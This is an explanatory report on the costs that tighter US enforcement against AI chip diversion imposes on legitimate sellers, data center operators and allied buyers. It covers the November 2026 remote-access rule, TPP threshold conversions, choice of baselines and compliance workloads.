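# What tighter enforcement against AI chip diversion costs legitimate trade and allied AI projects

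## How AI chips are sold abroad, diverted and controlled

AI chips are the processors that companies use to train and run large AI models. American firms, above all Nvidia, design most of the best ones. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted their export to China, arguing that they help China's military and its weapons programs. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces these controls. Diversion is the movement of a controlled chip to a buyer or place that its export authorization, or the law, does not allow. Much of it passes through third countries, so BIS cannot fight it without affecting trade between companies that have no dealings with China. Those companies face paperwork, delays and lost orders as a result.

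### From the designer to the tenant

Nvidia designs its chips and pays a foundry, usually TSMC in Taiwan, to make them. A server maker such as Dell or Super Micro then builds the chips into servers. Large customers buy servers directly, while smaller ones often go through a distributor, which may hold stock and resell it. The buyer is often a cloud builder, a company that installs the servers in a data center and rents out computing time. The tenant, an AI lab or other business, rents that time without owning or handling the chips.

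Each party knows its direct customer fairly well but knows much less about that customer's buyers. A distributor knows who is paying and where to deliver, but when it buys for stock, it may not yet have a buyer to name. BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) suggests that sellers ask every customer whether it will use the goods, stock them, resell them to a named party, or rent out their computing power. The answers are reliable only if customers are honest, although the guidance also recommends site visits or independent auditors.

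How much a cloud provider knows about a tenant depends on the size of the deal. A company that asked BIS about cloud services in 2008 stated that a provider cannot see which application a customer is running. That is still a fair description of a small account opened online, but not of a tenant that takes most of a data center for years. According to Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026), which summarizes Wall Street Journal reporting, the Chinese company ByteDance is the anchor customer for about $2.5 billion of hardware that Aolani Cloud runs in Malaysia. Nvidia also asked its cloud partners outside China to keep Chinese customers below a set share, which has ranged from 30 to 49 percent. Since Nvidia can ask for such a cap, it evidently knows something about its partners' tenants, at least in the largest deals.

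The goods and the invoice can go to different places at any of these steps. Suppose an Asian cloud group pays from its finance office in Singapore, has the servers delivered to a contractor for assembly, and installs them in Johor, Malaysia. The sale involves three addresses, or four if the group's headquarters is elsewhere. The 2025 guidance therefore distinguishes the purchaser from the intermediate consignee (who handles the goods on the way), the ultimate consignee (who receives them at their destination) and the end user.

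Sales "to" a country can mean several things, which matters when estimating costs from company accounts. Nvidia reported $12.4 billion of China revenue for the six months through July 2026, about 7 percent of its total, Parekh notes. Culper Research, a short seller (an investor that profits when a share price falls), put the China-driven part of the previous fiscal year's revenue above 20 percent by counting customers outside China. The two figures cover different periods and use different definitions of a Chinese sale, so both could be right.

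### What the rules cover

An export license is government permission for a particular export, re-export or transfer of a controlled item. US law starts from freedom to trade: under BIS's *General Prohibitions*, a person needs no license unless the regulations say so. Five kinds of fact decide the matter:

- the technical classification of the item
- the country of ultimate destination
- the end user
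- the end use
- the conduct of the parties, such as financing or freight forwarding for a weapons project

The list does not include the billing address. The regulations treat goods that pass through one country on their way to another as exports to the second country.

US export rules still apply to a chip after its first sale. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* distinguishes exports, which leave the United States, from re-exports, which go from one foreign country to another, and in-country transfers, which change the end user or end use within one foreign country. Moving a server from Malaysia to Thailand is a re-export. Selling it to another company in Malaysia is an in-country transfer, and US rules can apply even though the server has not crossed a border.

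Most advanced chips are made in Asia, so jurisdiction over American goods alone would not cover them. The "foreign direct product" rule extends US jurisdiction to a foreign-made advanced chip if the chip is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or if it is made in a plant whose major equipment is such a product. For advanced chips, the rule applies to every destination. Nearly every leading plant depends on such equipment, so BIS can regulate nearly every leading AI chip, including those that never enter the United States.

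A chip can be subject to US export rules without needing a license. In May 2025, BIS declined to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme. According to the law firm Miller & Chevalier, sellers could then ship freely to many destinations but faced strict controls for China and other listed countries. Sellers therefore faced few formalities in most friendly markets until the November 2026 rule singled out five of those markets.

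The governments of those markets can see the reach of US law as an intrusion. BIS may check a buyer before it grants a license and inspect the goods abroad after delivery. In its regulations, BIS promises to take due care and to act consistently with the host country's laws "to the extent possible".

### Knowledge as the trigger

A company that ships a chip without a required license breaks the rules, regardless of what it knew. But in sales to friendly countries, the danger is usually in who will use the chip or for what, and the seller's duty depends on what it knows. BIS explains in its "Know Your Customer" guidance that various requirements depend on a person's knowledge of the end use, end user or ultimate destination.

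"Knowledge" here covers both certainty and "an awareness of a high probability" that a fact exists or will come about. Compliance & Enforcement, a New York University blog, describes the latter as an equal alternative to actual knowledge. Criminal liability also requires willfulness. A seller cannot escape liability by declining to ask, because the 2025 guidance forbids companies to "self-blind". Nobody may finance, store, transport or service a controlled item while knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur in connection with it, so banks, warehouses and repair firms also have to watch for violations.

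Companies rely on warning signs, which BIS calls red flags. Several of the eleven in the 2025 guidance are obvious causes for concern: an unknown installation address, an end user registered at a law office, or a data center that cannot affirm that it has the power and cooling for the servers. Others are harder to interpret, such as a customer having received no advanced AI chips before October 2022. The guidance also advises sellers to check whether a new customer was founded after that date. Many legitimate cloud providers were, because the AI boom came later. An Indonesian start-up with a sparse website and a large first order can raise two or three flags without having done anything wrong.

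The seller then has to satisfy itself that the sale is legitimate or refuse it. Approving a bad sale risks penalties and damage to its reputation, while refusing a good one loses only the profit on that sale. When chips are scarce, it may not lose even that, because another customer will buy them. A careful company will therefore tend to refuse too many sales, even if no official orders it to.

### Smuggling, subsidiary purchases and rental

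Public debate tends to conflate three ways Chinese companies have obtained American computing power. These methods differ legally and call for different kinds of enforcement.

Physical smuggling moves chips to places or users that the law bars from receiving them. A buyer may lie about who will use the servers, a trading company may resell them, a shipment may continue through another country, or someone may remove the servers after installation. Stopping this requires checking buyers before the sale and locating hardware afterward. Because smugglers try to look like ordinary customers, ordinary customers are checked too.

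A Chinese company can also buy chips openly through a subsidiary in, say, Singapore, and keep them there. Although no chip enters China, the purchase has required a license since November 17, 2023, because BIS looks at where the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. The AI Diffusion Rule moved this requirement to another part of the regulations in January 2025. When BIS announced that it would not enforce that rule's new requirements, companies asked whether the older license requirement had lapsed too. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on May 31, confirmed that it had not. Enforcing the requirement mostly means tracing ownership, which is laborious when a buyer has several layers of investors.

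A Chinese company that rents pays for computing time in someone else's data center and buys no chips. BIS (2009) advised that providing computing capacity falls outside the export rules because the provider ships nothing to the user. The provider did not have to ask about a customer's nationality. BIS (2014) cited this position when a company asked about software that runs in the cloud. The law firm Wiley notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that US export controls did not bar data centers from renting to customers in places where the chips themselves would have needed a license.

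The 2009 opinion already warned that Americans could not knowingly support missile, chemical or biological weapons work through such services. The 2025 guidance added that supplying chips to train models for Chinese companies could require a license if the seller knew the models would be used for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Ordinary commercial rental needed no license until November 19, 2026, when BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect and required one for large rentals to companies headquartered in China.

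Before the new rule, serving Chinese tenants from data centers was widely treated as lawful, but it probably can't be called clearly lawful. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's client alert, says the rule makes "contestable assertions" about the legal status of data centers that had already served Chinese tenants. A dispute might arise, for example, if a cloud builder ordered servers only because a single Chinese tenant had agreed to take them all. That is close to buying on the tenant's behalf, and a purchase for a Chinese company already needed a license.

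Parekh divides Chinese labs' access to AI chips into direct exports, remote access and smuggling, and calls only smuggling illegal. This usefully corrects the claim that every chip serving a Chinese lab is contraband, but it omits purchases by subsidiaries, which can be made openly and still be illegal if the buyer has no license. Cost estimates should consider which of these channels a measure targets. A device that reports a chip's location may expose smuggling but will not reveal who is renting the chip remotely, and the reverse is true of tenant screening.

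### Two costs that need separate accounts

Restricting sales to China costs American companies the revenue they would have earned there. This loss comes from the controls themselves and changes with US policy toward China. In January 2026, for example, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved applications to sell certain chips to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The US government has since licensed some direct sales, but none of Nvidia's top Blackwell chips.

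This report covers the costs of enforcing the China restrictions in third countries, which are separate from the costs of the restrictions themselves. A cost comes from enforcement if it would disappear when everybody obeyed the restrictions without supervision. American companies would still forgo the same Chinese sales in that case, so those losses don't count. But nobody would need to investigate a Thai buyer's shareholders or hold up a shipment to Brazil, so the costs of such checks and delays do count.

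Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand are importing some $80 billion of AI chips in 2026, according to a former Biden administration official cited by Parekh. If tighter enforcement reduced that trade by 1 percent, the loss would be $800 million. However, part of the trade serves Chinese tenants, so not all of it counts as commerce that enforcement would disrupt unintentionally.

When a Malaysian data center loses a Chinese customer to the November 2026 rule, the lost rent could be counted as a cost of the controls or of enforcing them. BIS calls the new requirement a "logical extension" of existing controls, and its press release, BIS (2026), describes aligning remote access with the limits on physical shipment. On that view, the lost rent is an intended effect of the policy. The data center's owner, who invested while such rentals were allowed, will see it differently. It seems best to report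 this loss separately from the losses of lawful buyers caught by mistake.

### The kinds of cost and who bears them

The main complaints predate the November 2026 rule. When BIS (2023) revised the original chip controls, it published a summary of the comments it had received. One commenter warned that companies unsure of the rules would "over-comply" and restrict legitimate trade. Another expected a dramatic rise in compliance costs, with tens of millions of items to mark or analyze. A member of Congress passed on a constituent's fear that foreign products, some of them Chinese, would replace American ones. BIS rejected the charge that only a handful of experts could follow its rules, but accepted that controls imposed by one country alone can put its companies at a disadvantage.

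In April 2025 SIA (2025), the trade association of the US chip industry, made a broader complaint about the AI Diffusion Rule, saying that worldwide licensing would burden mainstream products used in gaming, education and agriculture. Morrison Foerster note that partner governments also protested against the rule. All these parties had an interest in looser rules, and their complaints don't measure the costs, but together they name nearly every kind of cost that an estimate has to cover.

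| Cost | What it consists of | Who bears it first |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance work | Screening customers, tracing ownership, applying for licenses, keeping records | Chip designers, server makers, distributors and cloud builders; BIS for its own staff |
| Delay and lost sales | Orders that wait for a license, shrink or fall through | Sellers, through lost revenue; cloud builders, through idle buildings and power contracts |
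| Wrongful refusals (false positives) | Lawful buyers whom a seller or BIS wrongly treats as a diversion risk | The refused buyer and its tenants; the seller only if nobody else takes the chips |
| Diplomatic damage | Resentment, weaker cooperation, reluctance to join US-led projects | The US government and the partner government |
| Substitution | Customers who switch to another supplier, usually a Chinese one | US chip companies, mostly in later years |

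Companies can also pass costs along the chain. A server maker, for example, may raise its prices to cover screening expenses, passing them on to a tenant in Jakarta. The cost categories also overlap. If a license takes so long that a buyer cancels and orders Chinese chips instead, the same lost sale could be counted twice, under delay and under substitution.

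## Deciding what a new rule changes and whom it reaches

All of these costs depend on which transactions a rule has changed, so an estimate has to start by comparing what a given sale required before the change with what it requires now. If the requirements are the same, the new rule has not directly added to the cost of that sale, even if its license takes a year. Sellers and banks sometimes also avoid sales that a rule leaves alone, but recognizing this as overreaction requires knowing which sales the rule legally affects.

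News coverage is a poor substitute for the text of a rule. The November 2026 rule restricts sales to data centers anywhere in the world that have tenants from arms-embargoed countries, and its 90-day period is for data centers that already served such tenants. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) instead described the rule as restricting sales to data centers located in those countries and giving companies with pending sales 90 days to obtain licenses. An estimator who relied on this account would look for the affected data centers in the wrong places and would wrongly assume that sellers to Malaysia had a 90-day grace period.

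### The two license requirements

Under the first new requirement, a company needs a license to ship or transfer advanced AI chips if it knows that a data center will use them to provide a "significant" volume of computing to certain foreign companies. These companies, mostly Chinese in practice, are headquartered in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country, or have an ultimate parent headquartered there. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 in total processing performance (TPP). BIS decides license applications case by case.

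The rule uses "SI", for "super intelligence", where earlier rules used "AI". BIS changed the term to follow an executive order, and "advanced SI semiconductors" means advanced AI chips.

The rule also covers later changes of use. Suppose a cloud builder in Germany buys servers for a local bank, loses the bank as a customer and leases the same machines to a Chinese lab. The builder then needs its own license if the lease is above the threshold. Morrison Foerster points out that this applies even to an owner who had no part in the original export. A company also can't avoid the control by building the chips into a foreign product, because the rule applies however small the product's share of US content is.

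The requirement still applies to goods, however. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* describes the rule as materially narrowing, but not fully reversing, the older position that renting out computing power is not an export. A data center inside the United States can install chips without exporting them, so the rule does not stop it from serving Chinese tenants. *No Red Flags*, an article in the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), notes that Chinese companies may legally build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad. Some of the rent that Malaysian operators lose could therefore go to American ones.

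BIS made an exception for "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses which products or videos to show a user. A Chinese social media company can rent any number of chips abroad to rank videos, but the data center operator needs a license if the company uses them to train a large language model. The hardware may be identical, so the exception's reliability depends on how well the operator knows what its customer is running.

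The second new requirement depends on the destination. Sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now requires a license, whoever the tenant is, so even a Thai hospital group with no Chinese customers needs one. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia* presents this as a way to block remote access in the five countries, which may well be part of the motive.

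The five-country requirement does not apply to buyers with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent, provided that the supplier reports the transaction. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data hall in Johor without a license, while a Malaysian or Japanese company there has to wait for one. BIS limited the exclusion to the country requirement, so the tenant requirement still applies if the American company leases the hall to a large Chinese tenant.

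The Secretary of Commerce may add countries to the list after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. BIS has also said it will consider import restrictions, new license requirements and other penalties for countries that tolerate evasion. A seller to the Philippines, for example, has no new paperwork today but has a new risk to consider when pricing a three-year contract.

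The November 2026 rule also affects chip manufacturing. An earlier rule requires chipmakers and packaging companies to presume that certain advanced chips are controlled AI chips unless they can show otherwise. The new rule gives them fewer ways to rebut that presumption when the chip's designer is in a place that needs a license for AI chips, a group that now includes five more countries. A Singaporean start-up designing a car processor, for example, could have its manufacturing delayed even if it has never bought an Nvidia server.

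### Deadlines and the period for comments

The rule took effect when it was published on November 19, 2026. Data centers already providing significant computing to D:5 or Macau companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions", which means a cloud builder would have trouble buying its next generation of chips.

Goods already in transit received a shorter grace period, which Morrison Foerster describes as a conditional 30-day savings clause for qualifying shipments. The thirtieth day is a Saturday, and AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news site's summary of the SemiAnalysis article, gives the last date as Monday, December 21. The clause does not help buyers whose servers were on order but still in the factory on November 19. The change applied to them immediately, so an estimate should start from that date.

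BIS issued the rule as an "interim final" rule, meaning it applied before the public could comment. Comments are due by January 19, 2027, and BIS could still change the threshold or the exceptions after that, so any estimate should give the date of the version it used. According to BIS, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, and BIS officials may need to consult them before answering companies' questions about how to interpret it.

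### Converting the threshold into chips and racks

TPP measures how much arithmetic a chip can do, adjusted for the precision of the numbers it works with. BIS made it a main yardstick in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The formula is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate, in trillions per second, of multiply-accumulate operations, each of which multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. The factor of 2 is there because engineers usually count the multiplication and the addition separately. A manufacturer's data sheet normally gives the doubled rate, so one can just multiply that figure by the bit length. If a chip supports several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

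Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. At 16 bits the chip is half as fast, but the bit length doubles, so the TPP is the same. Data sheets also advertise a rate twice as high for "sparse" calculations, which skip some of the zeros. BIS uses the ordinary "dense" rate, and an estimator who uses the sparse rate by mistake will conclude that half as many chips are enough to cross the threshold.

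| Nvidia chip | Dense operations per second | TPP per chip | Smallest number above 12,000,000 TPP | In servers or racks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,979 trillion at 8 bits | 15,832 | 758 | 95 eight-chip servers |
| B200, eight-chip server | 4,500 trillion at 8 bits | 36,000 | 334 | 42 servers |
| B200, 72-chip rack | 5,000 trillion at 8 bits | 40,000 | 301 | 5 racks |
| B300, 72-chip rack | 15,000 trillion at 4 bits | 60,000 | 201 | 3 racks |

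The B200 has two values because Nvidia runs it slightly faster in the large racks. Four full racks of 72 chips total 11.5 million TPP, just under the threshold, and a fifth rack crosses it.

Five racks are a small installation by industry standards. They draw roughly 0.6 megawatts and would cost $15 million to $20 million if each rack costs $3 million to $4 million. That is less than 1 percent of Aolani Cloud's $2.5 billion installation in Malaysia. The threshold exempts a Chinese university department or a small start-up, but not any tenant that the operator of a large data center would consider important.

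The threshold also stays fixed as chips improve. A tenant could rent 757 H100s without triggering the requirement, but only 200 B300s. Unless BIS raises the threshold, each new generation of chips will bring smaller customers under the rule, and an estimate based on 2026 deals will probably be too low for 2028.

TPP measures capacity, regardless of how long it is used. By TPP alone, a tenant that rents 800 H100s for an afternoon is above the threshold, while one that rents 700 for three years is below it, even though the second does far more computing.

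The rule adds up the computing supplied by "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describe as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Suppose an operator gives a Chinese customer 300 H100s at each of its sites in Frankfurt, Paris and Madrid. Each site provides about 4.7 million TPP. None reaches the threshold if the sites run independently, but if they work as one system, the total is 14.2 million and the operator needs a license. Since cloud companies link their sites to share work among them, many will have to add up their whole network or split off the part that serves Chinese customers. Morrison Foerster advise multi-site operators to consider such a separation.

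BIS is less clear about whether to count several small tenants separately or together. It refers in one place to computing power supplied to "an entity" and in another to "companies". Ten unrelated Chinese start-ups with 100 H100s each are all far below the threshold, but together they use 15.8 million TPP. A cautious operator will add them up until BIS advises otherwise. Anyone estimating the number of affected data centers should calculate it both ways, since the results could differ greatly for operators with many small accounts.

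### Finding the transactions in the gap

The table compares the treatment of typical transactions, assuming that no other restriction applies. "Large" means above 12,000,000 TPP.

| Transaction | Before November 19, 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Servers for an American-owned data center in Malaysia without large Chinese tenants | No license | No license, but the supplier reports |
| Servers for a Malaysian- or Japanese-owned data center in Malaysia | No license | License |
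| Servers for a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore | License | License |
| Servers for a German data center with a large Chinese tenant | No license | License |
| Servers for a German data center with one small Chinese tenant | No license | No license |
| Continued service to a large Chinese tenant that trains AI models | No license | License by February 17, 2027 |
| Continued service to a Chinese tenant that only runs a recommender system | No license | No license |
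| Rental to a Chinese company from a data center in the United States | No license | No license |

Half of the rows in the table show some change, and each of those needs a different count. For Malaysian and Japanese buyers, the estimator needs the number of orders to the five countries from companies without a US parent. For the German data center, the estimator needs the number of large Chinese tenancies worldwide, which nobody publishes. For American-owned buyers, the count is of reports, which involve no wait for a decision. The estimator also has to separate existing services from new ones, because operators of existing services have already paid for their hardware.

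A single order can also fall under both requirements. A Malaysian-owned data center with a large Chinese tenant needs permission because of both its location and its tenant, so adding the two counts together would include it twice. The recommender exception does little to help this buyer order new servers, because the country requirement applies whatever the tenant does with them.

Some requirements that look new when the old and new texts are compared make little difference to buyers. Morrison Foerster notes, for example, that the rule restores license requirements for Country Groups D:1 and D:4, which list countries that raise national security or missile concerns and have long included several Gulf states. Buyers there needed licenses under the 2023 rules, and in 2025 US officials were still deciding on individual sales to the Gulf.

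### Choosing a baseline

The table's middle column describes the baseline, the rules as BIS was enforcing them on November 18, 2026. Other baselines are defensible, and using one can change the sign of the result as well as its size.

The alternative with the greatest effect is the AI Diffusion Rule, which remained in the published regulations until the November 2026 rule removed it. When BIS issued it in January 2025, it divided the world into three tiers. The United States and 18 close allies could trade chips with few limits, and arms-embargoed countries could receive almost none. Most other countries, including all five that now need licenses, were in the middle tier, where each country had a cap of about 790 million TPP for 2025 through 2027, or roughly 50,000 H100s. Buyers could take up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, outside the cap and without an individual license.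 Companies that BIS had approved as validated end users had separate, larger allowances.

These caps look very small beside the trade that has since developed. Each country's three-year cap of 790 million TPP equals about 22,000 B200 chips. At $50,000 each, including a share of the server and rack, those chips would cost $1.1 billion, or $3.3 billion for Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand together. Parekh cites an estimate that the three countries are importing some $80 billion of AI chips in 2026 alone. If BIS had enforced the caps, most of this trade would have needed special approval or would not have taken place, so the November 2026 rule is a relaxation by comparison.

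But no company ever had to comply with these caps, because BIS declined in May 2025 to enforce them. They would be a poor baseline for measuring what buyers have lost, though an official could cite them to make the new rule's costs look small, since they were law on paper. US regulatory analysis usually compares a new rule with the best guess at how the world would look without it, and by November 2026 hardly anyone expected the caps to return.

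A smaller complication is that BIS's guidance of May 31, 2026, confirmed that Chinese subsidiaries abroad still needed a license, which had been in doubt. A seller who had believed they did not may have lost such customers that summer. A comparison of sales in spring 2026 and spring 2027 would include those losses, although the November rule did not cause them.

Suppose, for illustration, that buyers in the five countries place 100 large orders a year, with 40 from American-owned companies, 10 from Chinese subsidiaries and 50 from everyone else.

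| Baseline | Orders that newly need a license | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rules as BIS enforced them on November 18, 2026 | 50 | Chinese subsidiaries already needed a license, and American-owned buyers are exempt |
| Rules as some sellers understood them before May 31, 2026 | 60 | The 10 Chinese subsidiaries appear to be new |
| AI Diffusion Rule as written | None, and 40 orders become easier | All 100 would have needed a license or an approved buyer |

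The first baseline is the best one for a headline figure because it compares what companies had to do on two consecutive days. It still needs a correction for changes that were about to happen anyway, such as Nvidia's limit on its cloud partners' Chinese customers. Ten days before the rule took effect, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported this limit as a quota of 51 percent non-Chinese business. If Nvidia had enforced the quota by capacity, a data center that had leased 80 of its 100 racks to Chinese tenants would have had to find other customers for 31 of them even without a new rule. Attributing the loss of all 80 to the rule, rather than the remaining 49, would overstate its effect by more than 60 percent.

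No one knows how firmly Nvidia would have kept to the quota, and the company may have adopted it partly because it expected regulation. Showing the correction as a separate line therefore seems wiser than including it in the main figure.

The baseline should also include BIS's January 2026 move to consider some direct chip sales to China case by case. A Chinese company that loses its rented computing capacity in Malaysia may be able to buy American chips at home, though less advanced ones. Nvidia would then recover part of the lost revenue, but the Malaysian data center operator would not recover any.

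### Comparing other ways to tighten enforcement

The same method works for measures that select transactions by criteria other than tenant or destination, such as ownership. The Affiliates Rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published in September 2025, extends the restrictions on certain blacklisted companies to businesses that they own at least half of. BIS suspended the rule that November, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) prolonged the suspension until January 10, 2027. The rule covers many goods besides chips and applies in every country, so a French machine-tool dealer might have more to do under it than a Thai data center. If the rule returns on that date, it will be in the middle of the 90-day period for existing cloud services. Either measure could then cause lost orders in early 2027, so an analyst would need to ask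 sellers why they refused.

Congress has considered a different approach in the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025. As introduced, the bill would require advanced chips to have a location verification mechanism before export to any foreign country, and exporters would have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been diverted or tampered with. It has no 12,000,000 TPP threshold or list of risky destinations, so it would cover a server bound for London as well as one bound for Jakarta. The bill would newly cover far more chips, but the burden for each might be small because the buyer would not have to wait for an official to approve the order. It would also do little about remote access, since a chip rented to a Chinese lab stays where its owner reported it.

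The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would give BIS authority over remote access, so the agency could restrict it without having to find an export or transfer of hardware. On December 4, 2026, Nanos and colleagues still listed this bill as pending, together with the MATCH Act, which concerns chipmaking equipment. The MATCH Act's costs would fall mainly on toolmakers and their customers, so an estimate for AI chips should exclude them.

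Supporters of such bills often try to attach them to the annual defense bill, which Congress passes nearly every year. A provision in one chamber's version may not become law. In October 2025 the Senate passed a defense bill that included the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer their products to American buyers before selling them to China and other countries of concern. Negotiators dropped the provision from the final law that December. Until both chambers agree on a text, it makes sense to estimate each proposal as a separate scenario, using its latest wording.

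The cost of a measure also depends on which measures came before it. If Congress had passed the Remote Access Security Act in 2025 and BIS had immediately used it to restrict large Chinese rentals, the lost rent would have counted as a cost of that law. Now that the November 2026 rule is in force, the same law would mainly add cases that the rule leaves out, such as tenants below the threshold and data centers in the United States, and only if BIS chose to regulate them. An estimate of the bill's cost made before November would include losses that operators have already suffered under the rule.

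## Counting the compliance work of sellers and data center operators

Companies do much of the compliance work before anyone applies for a license, and some of it is for sales that turn out not to need one. For example, a seller has to check a German buyer's ownership to establish that it has no Chinese parent. Counting only the orders that newly need a license therefore underestimates the work. A full estimate also includes the orders that a company checks and then ships without a license.

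*Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), an overview by the law firm Morgan Lewis, describes an exchange in which data centers and their suppliers get access to controlled technology and the government expects them to do much of the checking in return.

### What a seller does for one order

If a server maker receives an order from a Malaysian cloud builder for 50 eight-chip B200 servers at about $400,000 each, the order is worth about $20 million.

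The server maker first has to classify the goods. US rules give each controlled item a number, such as 3A090 for advanced chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them. A server maker can usually start from the chip designer's classification and classifies each product only once, so this step takes little work unless BIS changes its technical limits.

Tracing the buyer's ultimate parent takes longer. Suppose a fund in Hong Kong, which US export rules treat as part of China, owns 55 percent of a Singapore holding company, and the holding company owns 60 percent of the cloud builder. The fund controls the holding company, which controls the cloud builder, so a careful seller would treat the buyer as having a Chinese parent, even though multiplying the shares gives the fund only 33 percent of the cloud builder. A seller who stopped at the holding company would miss the fund.

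After BIS's guidance of May 2026, law firms told sellers to do this tracing for every advanced chip sale. Holland & Knight (2026) warned exporters and resellers not to treat the non-enforcement of the AI Diffusion Rule as a blanket safe harbor, and advised them to check corporate structure thoroughly. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) recommends tracing ownership to the ultimate beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control the company.

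The November 2026 rule again expanded what sellers have to check about buyers. Whether a sale needs a license still depends on where the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, but BIS now expects "robust due diligence" on any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in the listed countries. A Chinese shareholder with a 3 percent stake doesn't make a buyer Chinese, but the seller still has to find that shareholder to learn the size of the stake.

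The seller then goes through the warning signs in the May 2025 guidance, which are quick to notice but can take days to resolve. On a form that BIS published in January 2025 for chip foundries, for example, the company must state whether the customer lacks a website, whether its phone number has a different country code from its address, whether corporate records contradict its description of its business, and whether its senior managers overlap with those of a blacklisted company (BIS, 2025). For every "yes", the company has to write down how it resolved the problem. A Malaysian cloud builder with a finance office in Singapore could easily get a "yes" for its phone number. That takes a minute to explain, but to answer the question about managers, the company has to find out who they are and where else they work.

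The buyer then provides an end-use statement, declaring who will use the servers, where and for what, and usually promising not to resell them without permission. The seller compares this with what it has already learned. If the buyer names a data center in Johor, for instance, the seller will want to know that the building exists and has enough power for 50 servers.

The seller applies for a license only after completing these steps. If the buyer had an American parent, the seller would report the sale instead. In both cases, the seller keeps the records for five years. A distributor has the same tasks but often less information, because it may be selling to another reseller and have to ask that company for its customer's documents.

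### What a cloud builder does for its tenants

A seller's compliance work mostly ends with delivery, but a cloud builder has to keep checking on its customers. Five months before the November rule, Morgan Lewis' *Global Data Center Projects Face Expanding US National Security Scrutiny* (2026) advised operators to write export controls into their contracts, monitor customers' activity over time, examine risky deals more closely and set up a procedure for escalating suspicions.

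Identifying tenants is like the seller's search for a parent company, except that a cloud operator may have thousands of accounts. It can skip checking most of the small ones if it limits how many chips they can rent. Tenants that resell computing time are harder to check. The November 2026 rule covers "direct or indirect access", so it still applies when a Chinese lab rents through a Singapore reseller. The operator has no contract with that lab and depends on the reseller to identify it.

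The operator also has to measure how much computing power its Chinese customers have at any moment. Cloud software already records which chips each account is using, so the basic calculation is simple:

Group total = sum over all customers in the group of (chips assigned × TPP per chip)

For a Chinese company that rents B300s, the limit is 200 chips across all linked sites. The operator needs its license before the total exceeds that limit, so a monthly report would come too late. Customers can often add chips automatically when their workload grows, so the operator needs a hard limit in the software, perhaps with a warning at 160 chips (80 percent of the threshold).

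Some operators will prefer to separate their Chinese customers' machines from the rest. This costs more than the rewiring alone, because two separate pools need more chips than a shared one. Suppose the Chinese customers use at most 250 chips at once and everyone else uses at most 750, but their peaks come at different times of day, so together they never use more than 900. After the separation, the operator needs 1,000 chips. At $50,000 each, the extra 100 cost $5 million. The operator could instead accept occasional shortages, which would leave some customers without the chips they need at those times.

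Changes of use are hard to catch because they often happen outside the data center. A Chinese company can take over a tenant that was independent when it signed, without changing what the tenant runs. A customer relying on the recommender exception can also switch to training a language model at any time. Operators can ask customers to promise in the contract that they won't, but checking may mean looking at workloads that customers expect to keep private.

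The May 2026 guidance allowed "bona fide operators" of data centers to keep using chips they already had. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* notes that BIS did not define the term and advises operators to recheck their obligations whenever they take on clients, add capacity or change what they offer. For a growing cloud company, that could mean a review every few weeks.

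### The official estimates

BIS has to estimate how much paperwork its rules create, and its figures are tiny.

The January 2025 rule called for foundries and chip packaging companies to do more checks on the firms that design chips. BIS expected 375 more license applications a year at 29.4 minutes each, or about 184 hours. It also expected 1,704 other submissions to add 385 hours, or about 14 minutes each. The total is roughly 570 hours a year worldwide. The notice has no dollar figure, but at $100 an hour this would cost about $57,000.

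BIS expected its January 2026 change to reviews of chip sales to China to add 100 applications and 28.3 hours. But at the 29.7 minutes per application given in the same notice, 100 applications would take 49.5 hours. The discrepancy makes little difference in money, but it suggests that nobody checked the number very closely.

Under the same notice, each applicant must supply, among other things, a list of remote users in China and seven other places, details of the customer's screening and security measures, evidence that American buyers will not have to wait longer, and a commitment to have an independent American laboratory test a sample of the chips. BIS expects reporting the laboratory's results to add only a "minimal" burden, but it does not estimate the cost of the tests.

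BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) still used the estimate of 29.7 minutes per application in November 2026. If the November rule on remote access led to 1,000 applications a year, they would take 495 hours at that rate, or about $50,000 of staff time.

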